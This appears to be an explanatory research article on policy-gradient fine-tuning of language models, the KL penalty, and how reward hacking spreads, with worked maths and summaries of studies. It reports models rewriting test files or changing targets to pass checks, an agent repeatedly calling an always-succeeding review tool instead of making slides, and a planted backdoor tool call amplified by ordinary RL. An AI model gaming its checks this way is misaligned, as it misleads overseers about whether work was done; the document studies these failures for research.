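# Reward hacking and training instability in policy-gradient fine-tuning without KL regularisation

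## How policy-gradient fine-tuning works and where the KL penalty enters

In policy-gradient fine-tuning, a pretrained language model produces several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use the method to align chatbots with people's preferences and to improve models at mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers. Its best-known failure is reward hacking, in which the model learns a kind of response that scores well without doing the intended task. Training may also become unstable and lose earlier gains. The traditional safeguard, which many recent runs omit, is a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

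A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a distribution over possible responses to any prompt. Policy-gradient methods come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which such a distribution is called a policy. Here, "the policy" means the model being trained.

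### What the score measures

During training, developers cannot directly compute how well a response matches what they want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the true reward, which expresses the desired behaviour, from the proxy reward, which stands in for it during training. The proxy may come from a reward model (a network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer), another language model acting as judge, or a program that compares the final answer with a stored one. Researchers estimate the true reward using a measure that is not used in training, such as a held-out test or a stronger judge.

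A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they close per hour also relies on a proxy. Closing more calls usually means helping more customers, but once staff notice that hanging up also closes a call, that may no longer be true.

Human judgement can have the same kind of gap. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write summaries that paid labellers would prefer. The labellers chose its summaries over human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, although a good summary was supposed to be more than an extract. The researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copying because it is a quick way to check accuracy. The proxy had some value, since copied sentences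 are usually true. Of 30 news summaries, 29 were accurate after training, compared with 6 of 30 before.

### One training step

A step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the policy generates a group of responses, and the scorer gives every response a reward. The trainer subtracts a baseline, roughly the reward to expect on that prompt, and changes the weights so that responses above the baseline gain probability and responses below it lose some. The rule behind the change is the REINFORCE gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

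∇J(θ) = E[ (R(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, and J(θ) is the policy's average reward. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to raise a quantity fastest. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, R(x, y) is the reward, b(x) is the baseline, and E[…] is an average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The difference R(x, y) − b(x) is the advantage, which determines by its sign whether the response becomes more or less likely, and by its size how much.

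The gradient is computed through the policy's probabilities, not through the scorer, so the reward can come from anything that returns a number, such as a unit test or a person's click. This also means that the update contains no information about why a response scored well. In the simpler algorithms, every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether it is part of the decisive step or padding.

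Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the average stays the same because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. This is because probabilities sum to one, so any increase for some responses is matched by a decrease for others. Without a baseline, if all rewards were positive, training would push up the probability of every sampled response, including bad ones, and good responses would gain on bad ones only by being pushed up more.

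Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm for language models, estimates the baseline with an extra network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It scores each response against the others for the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

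G is the number of responses in the group, rᵢ is the reward of response i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a reward from the group's mean.

Suppose the prompt is 17 × 24, the group has four responses, and a program gives each response a reward of 1 if its answer is 408 and 0 otherwise. If one response is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

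| Final answer | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage | Log-probability after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | rises |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | falls |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | falls |
| 48 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | falls |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. If a reward model had scored the four responses 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the advantages would have been practically the same, even though those scores barely differ. With right-or-wrong rewards, a single success in a group of G receives an advantage of √(G − 1), which is nearly 8 at the 64 samples per question that *DeepSeekMath* used. If all responses earn the same reward, the formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions.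 Every advantage is then zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoids this waste by discarding such prompts. Some researchers, including Ackermann and colleagues, skip the division and train with the plain difference from the mean. Lambert points out that dividing gives extra weight to prompts that nearly all responses get right or nearly all get wrong.

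### Clipping

Generating responses is expensive, so trainers often make several updates from one batch, commonly up to four. After the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. The importance ratio ρ corrects for the mismatch: it is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old, the policy that sampled it. PPO and GRPO then maximise, for each token, a clipped surrogate objective, "surrogate" because it stands in for the average reward:

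min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

A is the advantage. The clip function leaves ρ unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer bound. ε is usually 0.2, so the bounds are 0.8 and 1.2. GRPO averages the expression over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group.

For a token with a positive advantage, the objective rises with ρ until ρ reaches 1.2, so the update makes the token more probable. Above 1.2 the objective is flat and its gradient is zero, so the token's term no longer raises its probability. For a token with a negative advantage, the objective is flat below 0.8. The min keeps the gradient nonzero when the policy has moved the wrong way, for instance when a token with a negative advantage has become more probable, so that the update can reverse the mistake.

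The clipping band tightly limits how much a rare token's probability can increase, but it places no limit on increases for common tokens. In *DAPO*'s example, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before clipping applies, while the ceiling for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability.

Clipping restrains the policy within one batch but does not tie it to its starting point. Each new batch comes from the latest policy, which becomes the new π_old, so the ratio starts again at 1. A token probability of 0.01 that grew by the full 20% with every batch would pass 0.9 after 25 batches. When trainers make a single update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio is still 1 at the time of the update, so clipping has no effect.

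### The KL penalty

A KL penalty measures distance from a fixed point. The trainer keeps a frozen model, usually the one that training started from, as the reference model π_ref, and maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the proxy reward and β sets the price of distance. At β = 0 there is no penalty. The divergence is itself an average over responses y that the policy has sampled:

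KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

To estimate the KL divergence, we sample many responses from the policy, divide each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy generates responses that the reference model would rarely generate.

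Suppose the reference model gives a trick answer 1% of the time and training raises that to 99%. The divergence is then about 4.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With β at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the penalty is 0.45 reward points. If the trick answer earns a whole point more than ordinary answers, the change still increases the reward after the penalty is subtracted.

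The KL divergence can penalise a policy much more for adding new responses than for dropping existing ones. If a policy starts with two equally likely answers and drops one, the divergence is only 0.69 nats, but it can grow without limit if the policy adopts responses to which the reference model gives almost no probability. The divergence compares only probabilities, so a bad answer that the reference model often gives incurs little penalty. The penalised objective has an exact solution, which is a reweighted version of the reference model. Trainers can subtract the penalty from the reward or, as in GRPO, include it directly in the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises.

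### Two kinds of collapse

Training collapse can mean a fall in either the true reward or the proxy reward. In performance collapse, the true reward falls steeply while the proxy reward stays high or keeps rising. In reward collapse, the proxy reward falls steeply, often within a few updates.

A reward collapse is immediately visible on the training chart, so anyone watching can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. A performance collapse looks like success on the same chart, and only a measurement from outside training reveals it. The two also have different causes. Performance collapse requires a flaw in the scoring that the policy can exploit. Reward collapse is a breakdown of the optimisation in which the policy loses the ability to earn the training reward, and it can happen even with a flawless scorer. Repairing the scorer may therefore fix performance collapse without fixing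 reward collapse, and evidence that a KL penalty prevents one is little evidence that it prevents the other.

### Where the penalty came from, and why some developers dropped it

The KL penalty predates the fine-tuning of large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) borrowed it from control theory to train networks that composed melodies and proposed drug-like molecules. The rewards were based on rules of music theory and measures of a molecule's usefulness. The researchers did not trust these rewards to be complete, so they penalised divergence from a frozen copy of the network that had learned from real data.

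Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, then applied KL control to chatbots. Part of the reward was for asking questions. Without the KL penalty, the bot asked a question in every turn and ran every turn to the 30-token limit, producing lines such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and shifted towards polite, cheerful ones. People who chatted with the bots rated the penalised versions between 14.0 and 14.7 in total across five scales, and the unpenalised one 11.9. The comparison applies only in part to policy gradients, because these bots used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible next token. They also learned from a fixed store of recorded conversations, which tends to make those estimates too high.

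Ziegler and colleagues introduced the KL penalty to policy-gradient training from human preferences, using PPO. It kept the policy's output varied and within the range where the reward model was still valid. In their story-writing tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only the style of a continuation. They also showed performance collapse without the penalty. With a sentiment classifier as the scorer, the policy answered quite different prompts with the same string, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly", and the classifier rated the output 99.97% positive. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping next-token probabilities spread out, still produced gibberish.

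A coding error in the same project exposed a limit of the penalty. The error reversed the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place, so the model learned to continue any prompt with coherent but sexually explicit text, which the labellers had been told to rate lowest.

*DeepSeekMath* kept the KL penalty, with β = 0.04. A year later *DAPO* removed it, arguing that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting distribution. *DAPO* also scored answers with a program, because reward models invite hacking. It reached 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, against 30% for ordinary GRPO, but its step-by-step breakdown attributes the gain to other changes and does not list removing the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert argues more broadly that program-checked rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward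 models. When OLMo-2-7B, an open model, was trained with β = 0 in a run shown in the lecture, the reward climbed over about a million responses while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert describes as healthy.

Ackermann and colleagues agree that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, but warn that leaving it out risks reward hacking when the scorer is a reward model or a judge. Scoring with a program does not rule out reward hacking either, because many programs give part of the reward for putting the answer in the required format, and a policy can collect that part without solving the problem.

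## How a policy settles on an exploit

An exploit is usually rare when training begins. A policy might tamper with the test file on one programming problem in a hundred, or put a guess in the required format when it cannot find the answer. A few hundred updates can make such responses the norm, even where honest solutions earn the same reward. This happens partly because of how training changes the probabilities on a single prompt, and partly because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes its responses to others.

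### The likelier of two rewarded responses gains

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every option. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. To keep the algebra short, suppose there is only one prompt and each complete response y has its own logit z_y:

π_y = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z)

Suppose also that the reward r_y is either 1 or 0. The average reward is then the pass rate V, the probability that a sampled response earns the reward. Its gradient with respect to one logit is

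∂V/∂z_y = π_y (r_y − V)

The term in brackets is the advantage, with V as the baseline. The factor π_y reflects how often the policy samples the response. A response with a probability of 5% appears in about one in three groups of eight, and one with a probability of 2% in about one in seven. Both have the same advantage when they appear, but the advantage is applied more often to the more likely one.

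The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, because log(π₁/π₂) = z₁ − z₂. If both responses earn the reward and training follows the gradient, the log of the ratio changes at the rate

π₁(1 − V) − π₂(1 − V) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

This is positive whenever response 1 is the likelier of the two, so its lead keeps growing. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) derive the result in *Wrong the Same Way* and, following earlier theory, call it rich-get-richer behaviour. It is also one of the main ideas in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes what it learns.

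Suppose a policy produces an exploit 5% of the time and an honest solution 2% of the time, and divides the other 93% evenly among 93 wrong responses that earn nothing. The log of the ratio between the exploit's probability and the honest solution's initially grows at a rate of 0.03 × 0.93 = 0.0279. The table uses a step size of 10, which is large enough to show the change within a few updates.

| Updates | Exploit | Honest solution | Unrewarded responses | Pass rate | Exploit ÷ honest |
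|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 93.0% | 7.0% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 2.3% | 89.9% | 10.1% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 14.5% | 2.7% | 82.8% | 17.2% | 5.4 |
| 3 | 36.1% | 2.5% | 61.4% | 38.6% | 14 |
| 4 | 84.0% | 0.8% | 15.2% | 84.8% | 112 |

The honest solution has a positive advantage at every update, and its logit rises each time. But its probability falls from the third update on, because the exploit's logit rises much faster and the probabilities must sum to one. The pass rate keeps rising throughout. *SimHack* (2026), a paper on predicting reward hacking before a run begins, defines the onset of hacking as the first step where at least half of the sampled responses hack. Here that is the fourth update, although the exploit's probability was still under 15% two updates earlier.

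The factor 1 − V slows the drift as the pass rate approaches 1 but does not reverse it. Once almost every response passes, the reward gives almost no signal in either direction, and the honest solution stays rare.

### Why hard prompts favour the exploit

By the same formula, the honest solution gains on the exploit when a prompt is easy. If the policy solves a problem honestly 60% of the time and exploits it 5% of the time, the honest solution gains at a rate of 0.55 × 0.35, or about 0.19. The exploit gains on the honest solution only where the policy uses it more often. Difficulty lowers the honest solution's probability but leaves the exploit's roughly unchanged, because an edit that makes a test pass is no harder to write when the problem is difficult.

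The exploit can also become more common when problems are hard. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Countdown-Code* that OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes cheated on arithmetic puzzles when it failed to find a correct solution. GRPO strengthens the effect because it gives a lone success in a group the largest possible advantage, and on a problem the policy almost never solves, that success may well be an exploit.

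The derivation assumes small steps along the plain gradient, but most developers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. Li and colleagues point out that under Adam, an accepted wrong answer can start out less likely than the correct one and still overtake it.

### What makes a trait spread

Honest solving and exploiting are better described as approaches than as single responses, and they rarely succeed equally often. Suppose a policy tries to solve a problem honestly 99% of the time, with a 10% success rate, and uses an exploit that always works the other 1% of the time. The pass rate is 10.9%. Measured against that baseline, the average advantage is −0.009 for an honest attempt and +0.891 for an exploit attempt. Training therefore reinforces each honest success but makes honest attempts slightly less likely overall. An exploit that works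 more reliably than honest solving can become more common even if the policy rarely uses it at first.

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) shows how common a nearly absent behaviour can become this way. The experiments used Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In the supervised stage, where a model learns to imitate example responses, an attacker planted examples that taught the model to call an outside tool under the attacker's control. The tool always returned correct answers, so calling it earned more reward than the model's own attempts. After the supervised stage, the attack succeeded 0–0.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no tampering in its data or reward, raised that to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on held-out ones. Because the answers were correct, a check on answers alone would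 have missed the attack.

Ordinary reasoning training also changes which approaches a policy uses. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* reports that each reasoning pattern's success rate stays fairly stable during reinforcement learning, while the frequencies of the patterns shift. Much of the improvement comes from choosing better patterns more often, which the optimiser achieves mainly by changing a small number of critical tokens. A policy could move towards an exploit in the same way, using it more often without getting any better at carrying it out.

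Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantitatively describing the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. Apollo Research argues that discussion of why traits spread currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments. The team tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. They want developers to be able to identify the pressure that spreads a misaligned trait and act on it instead of suppressing the symptom.

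The right fix for an exploit depends on why it spreads. Easier prompts might help if it spreads because honest attempts mostly fail. If it spreads because the scorer accepts it on every prompt, the scorer matters more than prompt difficulty.

### How one prompt's reward changes another prompt's answer

In a real model no response has its own logit. All logits come from one set of weights, so an update computed on one prompt changes probabilities on the rest. Li and colleagues describe this with a drift decomposition taken from earlier work on fine-tuning. With N prompts, the log-probability of response y to prompt x changes at the rate

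d/dt log π(y | x) = (1/N) Σ_x′ Cov[ r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′)) ]

The sum runs over every training prompt x′, including x itself, and the covariance is over responses y′ that the policy samples for x′. The tangent kernel K is the inner product of the gradients of log π(y | x) and log π(y′ | x′). It is positive when the gradient step that makes y′ more likely on x′ also makes y more likely on x. If each prompt had separate weights, K would be zero between different prompts, and only the rewards on x would affect π(y | x).

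Now take one wrong answer, h, and suppose that the gradients for h on different prompts point in similar directions. The main part of the covariance at prompt x′ then reduces to

κ · π(h | x′) · (r(x′, h) − V)

where κ is the strength of the link between the two prompts. If the verifier (the program that checks answers) accepts h on x′, the bracket is 1 − V, and training on x′ makes h likelier everywhere. If the verifier rejects h on x′, the bracket is −V, and training on x′ makes h less likely everywhere, including on prompts where h earns the reward.

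Li and colleagues define the universality u of a wrong answer h as the fraction of prompts on which the verifier accepts it. When h is equally likely on every prompt and the links are equally strong, the total push on h is proportional to u − V, where V is the pass rate. If the verifier accepts h on 48 of 64 prompts, u is 0.75. At a pass rate of 50%, the accepting prompts contribute 48 × 0.5 = 24 units of upward push and the rejecting prompts contribute 16 × 0.5 = 8 units of downward push, so h becomes more likely. At a pass rate of 90%, the upward push is 48 × 0.1 = 4.8 units and the downward push is 16 × 0.9 = 14.4 units, so h becomes less likely. Training can therefore amplify a wrong answer early and suppress it once the pass rate exceeds u.

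If h is more likely on some prompts than on others, u no longer gives the balance. The balance then depends on how much of the policy's probability of h, weighted by the links, lies on prompts where the verifier accepts h. The verifier's overall error rate does not appear in the formula.

### The multiplication experiment

To test this, Li and colleagues chose a task small enough that they could compute the probability of every response to every prompt at every step, so their measurements had no sampling error. The 64 prompts were the products of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible responses were the 100 strings from "00" to "99". The policy was a two-layer transformer with about 102,000 parameters.

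The verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong string on each prompt. The researchers varied how many prompts had the same wrong string, from one (u = 1/64) to all of them (u = 1). Every prompt had exactly one accepted error, so the verifier's false-positive rate stayed constant.

The experiment started with a base model trained on examples that made it good at some products and poor at others, with 3% of the training target assigned to wrong strings that the verifier accepts. This model gave the correct answer with an average probability of 0.441. Its hack fraction, the probability that a rewarded response is wrong, averaged over prompts, was 0.128. It then went through 400 steps of policy-gradient training without a KL penalty, with ten random seeds for each condition and several learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights. The main comparison used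 the smallest learning rate that came within 0.001 of the best verifier reward. A developer could choose the learning rate this way without knowing the true accuracy.

The average hack fraction ended at 0.160 when all prompts shared one wrong string, but fell to 0.025 when each wrong string belonged to a single prompt. True accuracy ended at 0.840 with the shared string and 0.974 with the separate ones. This difference between the conditions is much better supported than the shared-string condition's apparent rise above the base model. The ten shared-string seeds ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and one very high seed pulled up the average. Their median, 0.11, was below the base model's value.

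Other settings produced clear amplification. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO, using groups of eight sampled responses, and with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lacks Adam's rescaling. The table gives the average change in hack fraction from the base model, excluding two settings where training diverged.

| Training method | Learning rate | Change at u = 1/64 | Change at u = 1 | Seeds with a rise at u = 1 | Final proxy reward at u = 1 |
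|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, exact gradient | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 2 of 10 | 0.997 |
| Adam, exact gradient | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 5 of 10 | 1.000 |
| Adam, exact gradient | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 10 of 10 | 1.000 |
| Adam, exact gradient | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 10 of 10 | 1.000 |
| GRPO, sampled | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 | 3 of 10 | 0.996 |
| GRPO, sampled | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 | 10 of 10 | 0.998 |
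| GRPO, sampled | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 | 10 of 10 | 1.000 |
| SGD | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 |
| SGD | 1 | +0.153 | +0.771 | 9 of 10 | 0.906 |

In every row, the widely accepted wrong answer does better than the narrowly accepted one. Whether either rises above its starting share depends on the learning rate. At the SGD learning rate that the selection rule favoured, the hack fraction with the universal wrong answer reached 1.000 and true accuracy fell to 0.000. The four Adam runs with a universal wrong answer ended with hack fractions ranging from slightly below their starting value to almost 1, but their proxy rewards were nearly identical, so a developer who tuned the learning rate on reward alone could not tell these runs apart.

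The best evidence that shared weights cause the pattern comes from a control in which every prompt got its own copy of the transformer. The copies started from the same checkpoint, and each trained only on its own prompt. The hack fraction no longer rose measurably with universality. Each doubling of the number of prompts sharing a wrong answer raised it by 0.0019, which is within the noise, compared with 0.0210 for a single shared model. With the universal wrong answer, the copies kept a true accuracy of 0.959.

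Another control used the same base model each time and varied only what the verifier accepted. The base model gave the shared wrong string about the same probability on every prompt, whether or not the verifier accepted it there. Training then suppressed the string even when half of all prompts accepted it. In the main experiment, when only one prompt accepted a wrong answer, the base model gave that answer a probability of about 3.3% on that prompt and about 0.5% on the others, so training had less probability to push down on each rejecting prompt. Universality therefore matters through the base model's initial probabilities, and a verifier error is most dangerous when it matches a mistake that the model already makes across prompts.

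Li and colleagues gave the verifier both kinds of error, so that it accepted one wrong string on every prompt and another specific to each prompt. They then fixed one kind or the other, removing the same number of errors each time. Compared with removing the prompt-specific strings, removing the shared string left true accuracy 8 percentage points higher at the lower learning rate and 38 points higher at the next learning rate up. The proxy reward stayed at 0.973 or above throughout.

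The formula left out about as much as it explained. When the researchers compared it with the exact effect of other prompts, it gave the right direction for 93% of averages over prompts but only 70% of individual prompts. They had also planted the exploit, which was a two-digit string. In a large model, a shared exploit is more likely to be a strategy whose wording varies between prompts, and nobody has measured whether its gradients align as closely.

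Work on larger questions suggests something similar, though with less evidence. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning aimed at reward can start out very improbable and still dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diversity it needs. This is plausibly because diversity favours whatever earns reward across many tasks over tricks that work on only one. *SimHack* also hints that some prompts matter more than others. Its method identified the training prompts that contributed most to hacking, and changing the prompt selection delayed hacking in later runs.

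### Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues studied amplification in ordinary language models with billions of parameters. Their environment, Countdown-Code, is based on a number game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can change both. The intended solution is to fill in a valid expression, but the model can also pass by changing the target to one it can reach, or by rewriting the test to return "true" for any expression. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, and the true reward depends on whether the expression solves the original problem.

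The researchers first ran GRPO directly on eight instruction-tuned models. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six improved at the actual game, even though they had the same loopholes.

The researchers then added a supervised stage. They collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way of filtering such data. Hacks that passed the test remained, making up about 1.2% of the filtered examples (fewer than 200). After this stage the models still almost never hacked, but once GRPO began, most of the larger ones learned the exploit within 100 steps. Hack rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation.

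Hacking stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B, however, and below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. To find out whether these models had been exposed to too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and tested three small models. Hacking began earlier when the share of hacks was higher. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hack rate of roughly 80% at all three levels. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at 45–52% when 10% or 20% were.

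The 5% set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the original data, yet Llama-3.2-3B adopted the exploit much more after training on it. The softmax result would predict this, because it depends on how likely the exploit is relative to honest solutions, not on how many examples taught it. However, the comparison is confounded because the smaller set also contained fewer honest solutions.

The examples of o4-mini's hacks also affected which exploit a model settled on. Both models could rewrite the test or change the target. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the examples, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from GRPO alone, changed the target every time and never edited the test file.

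### Does training inherit exploits or amplify them?

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to exploits that the base model already had. The inheritance view is that a trained model hacks because its base model did. Li and colleagues cite Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which compares flawed and repaired test suites and suggests that the base model already produced the wrong programs found after training. They also cite an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which validation reward stayed within one point of training with clean rewards when up to 20% of the verifier's judgements were wrong. That result is weaker evidence about exploits than it looks, because random errors give the policy no consistent behaviour to learn.

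On the amplification view, training makes a rare exploit common, as it did in Countdown-Code. The two views overlap, since a policy must have some probability of sampling an exploit before training can reinforce it. They differ on whether exploits take a growing share of the rewarded responses.

The share of passes that are hacks can be misleading when it is pooled across prompts. Suppose a policy passes an easy prompt 90% of the time, with 1% of the passes being hacks, and a hard prompt 10% of the time, with half of the passes being hacks. Over both prompts together, 5.9% of the passes are hacks. If training raises both pass rates to 100% without changing the share of hacks on either prompt, the combined share rises to 25.5%. The increase occurs only because the hard prompt now supplies half of the passes, but it could be mistaken for amplification. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by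 computing the share on each prompt before averaging.

At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, a policy inherits the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded responses. Li and colleagues moved their policy towards that optimum by raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 in the condition where each prompt had its own wrong answer. The hack fraction returned to its base value, as the theory predicts. But training without the penalty had suppressed these wrong answers, so the penalty lowered true accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Inheritance therefore helps only when training without the penalty would have raised the hack fraction.

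The Countdown-Code results do not fit pure inheritance. If training only moved probability from rejected responses to accepted ones and kept the accepted ones in the same proportions, no honest solution could become less likely. But Khalifa and colleagues found that some models abandoned correct solutions as hacking spread, and their true reward collapsed. Probability must therefore have moved to the exploit from honest solutions as well as from failures. Still, the difference between the two Qwen models suggests that the kind of exploit was partly inherited from the examples, even though training made it much more frequent.

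Li and colleagues suggest that universality explains why earlier studies disagree. In Countdown-Code, rewriting the test works on every problem, so no prompt makes the exploit less likely. The flaws in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* are specific to individual tasks, so the mechanism Li and colleagues propose predicts that exploits would grow much less. Their experiment shows that the same algorithm can suppress one exploit and amplify another, so neither view holds in general. It does not show that universality explains the earlier disagreement, because nobody has measured universality in those studies' models. The explanation also fits imperfectly, because Chuyifei Zhang found that exploits held steady with task-specific flaws, whereas training usually suppressed them in the multiplication model. Zhang has released the responses from those runs, and Li and colleagues propose using them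 to measure how widely the models repeated the mistakes that the tests accepted.

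## When real performance collapses while the measured reward rises

A policy that has learned an exploit may still do useful work on some prompts, but in the worst cases it stops doing the task altogether while the training reward keeps rising. This happened in *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026), which used GRPO with no KL penalty to train an agent to make business presentations.

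### The slide-making agent

The agent, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, called one of 14 tools on each of up to 35 turns, for example to search the web, write an outline, create a slide or review the deck. The researchers set β to 0 and the clipping range to 0.2, and sampled two responses per group. They scored decks from 0 to 1 on six criteria, including structure, appearance and how well a language model could guess the original brief from the slides alone.

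On 48 briefs, the model averaged 0.544 before training, 0.724 at step 200 and zero at step 300. Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that supplied the training demonstrations, averaged 0.794.

| Training steps | Mean training reward | Deck quality at a saved checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | 0.544 (before training) |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | |
| 200–249 | −0.593 | 0.724 (step 200) |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | |
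| 300–349 | −0.238 | 0 (step 300) |
| 400–449 | −0.105 | |
| 500 onwards | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0 (step 1,000) |

At training step 1,000, the agent called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. The tool reports success whatever state the deck is in, and each successful call added 0.01 to the reward, for a total of 0.35 per episode. At step 300, the agent still took two useful actions before it began calling the review tool repeatedly.

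Producing a good deck would have earned more reward than reviewing did. Apart from small bonuses, the reward for each turn was the change in deck quality, and over an episode those changes add up to the quality of the final deck. An episode with a final quality of 0.724 would also have earned 0.1 for finishing and 0.01 for each successful action, for a total of about 1, nearly three times what the reviews earned.

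The useful tools could fail, however. Training deducted one point for a failed call and two for an output that the program could not parse. The recorded training reward never rose above zero, so its climb from −0.95 to −0.1 came mostly from avoiding penalties, which is easier with a tool that cannot fail.

The small groups strengthened the incentive to avoid creating slides. With two responses, GRPO's normalisation gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether they differ by 0.01 or by two points. Suppose one response reviews the deck and the other tries to create a slide. The second response gets +1 if the slide works and −1 if the call fails. By this arithmetic, creating slides becomes less likely whenever it fails more than half the time, however good the successful slides are.

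Clipping did not prevent the drift, because its limit resets with every batch. The drift was also not visible in the loss. The loss oscillated in a narrow band, as it normally does in GRPO, where the advantages in each group average to zero.

Rewards still varied a good deal around step 300, which the researchers also misread at first as healthy diversity in the agent's behaviour. When they ran the checkpoint, they found that the variation came from leftover habits of the base model. The best rewards, at 0.000, came from successful reviews, not successful slides.

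Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam name three causes: the missing KL penalty, the 0.01 bonus and the groups of two. They conclude that longer runs need β > 0, but leave KL-regularised training to future work. They also did not repeat the run without the bonus or with larger groups, so how much each cause contributed is unknown.

### Paying for format or brevity

Training can ruin a skill that the reward doesn't measure. In a small GRPO experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had to solve grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and put the answer between tags, but the reward depended only on the tags. In 20 steps, compliance with the format rose from 0.438 to 0.968 while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.060. By the end of the run, compliance was 1.000 and accuracy was 0.025.

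Once every response in a group has the tags, all the advantages are zero, so there is no training signal to restore accuracy. In a second run, 70% of the reward depended on the answer and 30% on the format. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and compliance from 0.390 to 0.838. Each condition had a single run and a small test set, so the modest accuracy gain is uncertain, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the near-total loss of accuracy in the format-only run.

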